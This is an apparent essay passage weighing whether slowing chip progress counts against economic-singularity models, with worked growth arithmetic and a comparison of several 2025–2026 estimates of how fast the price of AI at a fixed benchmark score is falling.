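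Chip progress affects the tests only indirectly. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, while productivity growth since 1949 showed no upward trend. If decades of very fast progress in computing did not speed up economic growth, a slowdown in computing is poor evidence about whether growth will speed up later. Computing's effect on growth was limited partly because the sector is small. Computers made up only about 2% of consumer spending in 2000.

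The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* counts only the six predictions from the main model and finds four rejected. It adds that the best estimates put σ for labour and capital below 1, which would rule out this kind of acceleration. When Nordhaus revised the paper for journal publication as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he added a test of σ and judged the result ambiguous because the estimates were too close to 1.

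But σ may change, because economists' estimates of it reflect what machines could do at the time. An AI system that can do an engineer's whole job replaces labour far more easily than a spreadsheet does. The post also stresses that this model is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity. The tests are good evidence that the United States was not approaching a singularity by 2014, but weak evidence about an economy with much more capable AI.

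Neither set of results covers the recent AI boom. Roodman's data end in 2019, and he didn't add any when he reposted the technical paper in 2026. The journal version of Nordhaus's paper came out almost two years before chatbots became popular.

### When one sector slows and the whole speeds up

Richard Jones warns in *Moore's Law, past and future* that technology "isn't a single thing that improves at a given rate". At any time, some technologies are speeding up, some are stagnating and some may be getting worse. The overall growth rate depends on the size of each technology as well as how fast it is growing.

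An economy can speed up over time even if its fastest-growing industry slows sharply. For example, an economy might produce 100 units, of which 99 come from ordinary industries growing by 2% a year and one comes from a new industry growing by 30%. The total grows by 2.3%. Ten years later, the new industry makes up about 10% of output. Even if its growth then drops to 20% a year, the total grows by 3.8%, which is faster than at the start.

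Hanson's model of economic history is similar. As Roodman describes it, the model adds together several exponentials, one for each major economic revolution. All of them were there from the start, but the faster ones began so small that they took far longer to become noticeable. On this view, a long period of steady growth is little help in predicting when the next jump will come.

Falling prices complicate the example, because an industry that produces more and more may still earn a smaller share of what people spend. Nordhaus gives a formula for two goods:

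yearly change in the ratio of their spending shares = (σ − 1) × (difference in productivity growth)

σ measures how readily consumers switch to the cheaper good. Suppose computers make up 2% of spending and their productivity grows 10 percentage points a year faster than productivity elsewhere. If σ is 1.25, their share of spending rises to about 2.6% in ten years. If σ is 0.75, it falls to about 1.6%, and the slow industries gradually come to dominate spending. Economists call this second outcome Baumol's cost disease.

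An essential input that stops improving can hold back everything that relies on it. If an AI system spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting for memory, infinitely fast arithmetic would make it only twice as fast. Slowing chip progress is therefore a much stronger argument against a singularity model if AI progress needs ever more computing power and nothing can replace that power.

Gains in chip performance and software efficiency can partly replace each other because their effects multiply. Suppose chips improve by 41% a year and software efficiency triples each year. After one year, the same money would buy 4.2 times as much work. If chip progress dropped to 10% a year and software kept its pace, the same money would still buy 3.3 times as much. But software progress might slow too, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

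Companies can also make up for slower improvement in chips by buying more of them. Growth from buying more chips has been exponential so far because spending has grown exponentially. Jones objects that this kind of growth is linear, unlike the old gains from shrinking transistors. His concern is still a good one, because twice as many chips cost about twice as much and spending can't outgrow the economy forever.

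### The price of a fixed level of AI performance

The price of AI at a given level of performance depends on both chips and software, so it can show how much chip progress still contributes. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens each AI model used to complete a test, then estimated how fast this cost fell for models with the same score. For the models with the best combinations of price and score, it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year on science and mathematics tests.

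Competition can lower prices without any technical progress, so Gundlach and colleagues made a separate estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that sell access to the same model have little room for large profits. After adjusting for the falling cost of hardware, the researchers attribute about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms.

Roodman has since made a similar estimate for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought* (2026). The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 47% each quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In the most striking case, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

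Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and the models' test scores, Zhu estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. A matched-model index, the method that missed improvements in Intel's processors, fell by only about 10% a year.

The estimates differ partly because Roodman tracks the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. Gundlach and colleagues also found a decline only about half as fast when they included models that were not the best value. Zhu's index also depends on the choice of tests. Dropping those whose questions may have leaked into the training data barely changed the ranking of the models but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year.

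The share of the decline that chips explain therefore depends heavily on the estimate. The table assumes chips improve by 41% a year and compares the logarithms of the yearly changes.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Share explained by chips |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | 13% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value models | 5-fold to 10-fold | 15–21% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms combined with chips | about 4.2-fold | 24% |
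| Zhu, quality-adjusted index | 2.1-fold | 47% |

Better chips account for less than half of the decline in every row. Software is probably the largest part of the rest, and smaller profit margins also contribute. Hardware may contribute more than the table shows, because developers often make a cheap model by training it on the output of an expensive one, and the computing that went into the expensive model doesn't appear in the price of using the cheap one.

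Image-recognition software was already improving faster than chips between 2012 and 2017. Software may have been ahead for a long time without anyone measuring it as carefully as transistors, so we can't conclude that progress has recently moved from hardware to software.

These figures also don't show that the growth rate is rising. Roodman and Bye report, from rougher evidence, that the rate has been about 13-fold a year since late 2021, which is very fast but constant. At any one level of performance, the price falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. Epoch AI's later estimate is higher than that of Gundlach and colleagues, but the two used different tests and periods, so the difference isn't evidence of acceleration.

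A reader of Roodman and Bye's article wondered whether AI companies were selling at a loss. Subsidies could explain low prices, but not a 13-fold fall every year unless they grew enormously as a share of costs. If customers had always paid half the true cost, prices would have fallen at the same rate as without the subsidy.

Another reader objected that real work also involves retries and people who check the results. If a task needs $10 of AI and $10 of human checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI lowers the total from $20 to $10.77. The next 13-fold fall saves only another 71 cents. Zhu found that the market price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use many more tokens per task. Buyers may be getting better work for the money, but a forecast that cheaper AI will speed up the economy needs to consider the cost of finished work as well as the cost of reaching a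 given test score.

### Larger gains at a lower growth rate

Defenders of a singularity can reply that the chip industry's absolute gains are larger than ever. TSMC, for example, added at least twice as many transistors per square millimetre between 2018 and 2025 as in the seven years before. Even if percentage growth has slowed, larger absolute gains make new things possible, such as letting a phone run a program that needed a data centre a few years earlier.

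But absolute gains can also rise when the growth rate is constant or falling, so they are weak evidence that the rate is rising. If rising gains were 95% likely under hyperbolic growth and 90% likely otherwise, observing them would raise the probability of hyperbolic growth from 20% to only about 21%. A defender of the model who predicted shorter doubling times can't switch to absolute gains after doubling times lengthen.

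A technology can still improve a great deal while its growth rate falls, so critics make the opposite mistake when they infer from a falling rate that little more will be achieved. Suppose a technology improves by 35% this year and its growth rate then shrinks by a twentieth every year, to 33.25% next year and so on. After 45 years it grows by only about 3.5% a year, and growth eventually approaches zero, but the technology ends up about 640 times as good as it was at the start. If a forecaster thinks human-level AI needs a thousandfold improvement in computing per dollar, this improvement would fall short by a factor of about 1.6, and doubling software efficiency would more than make up the difference.
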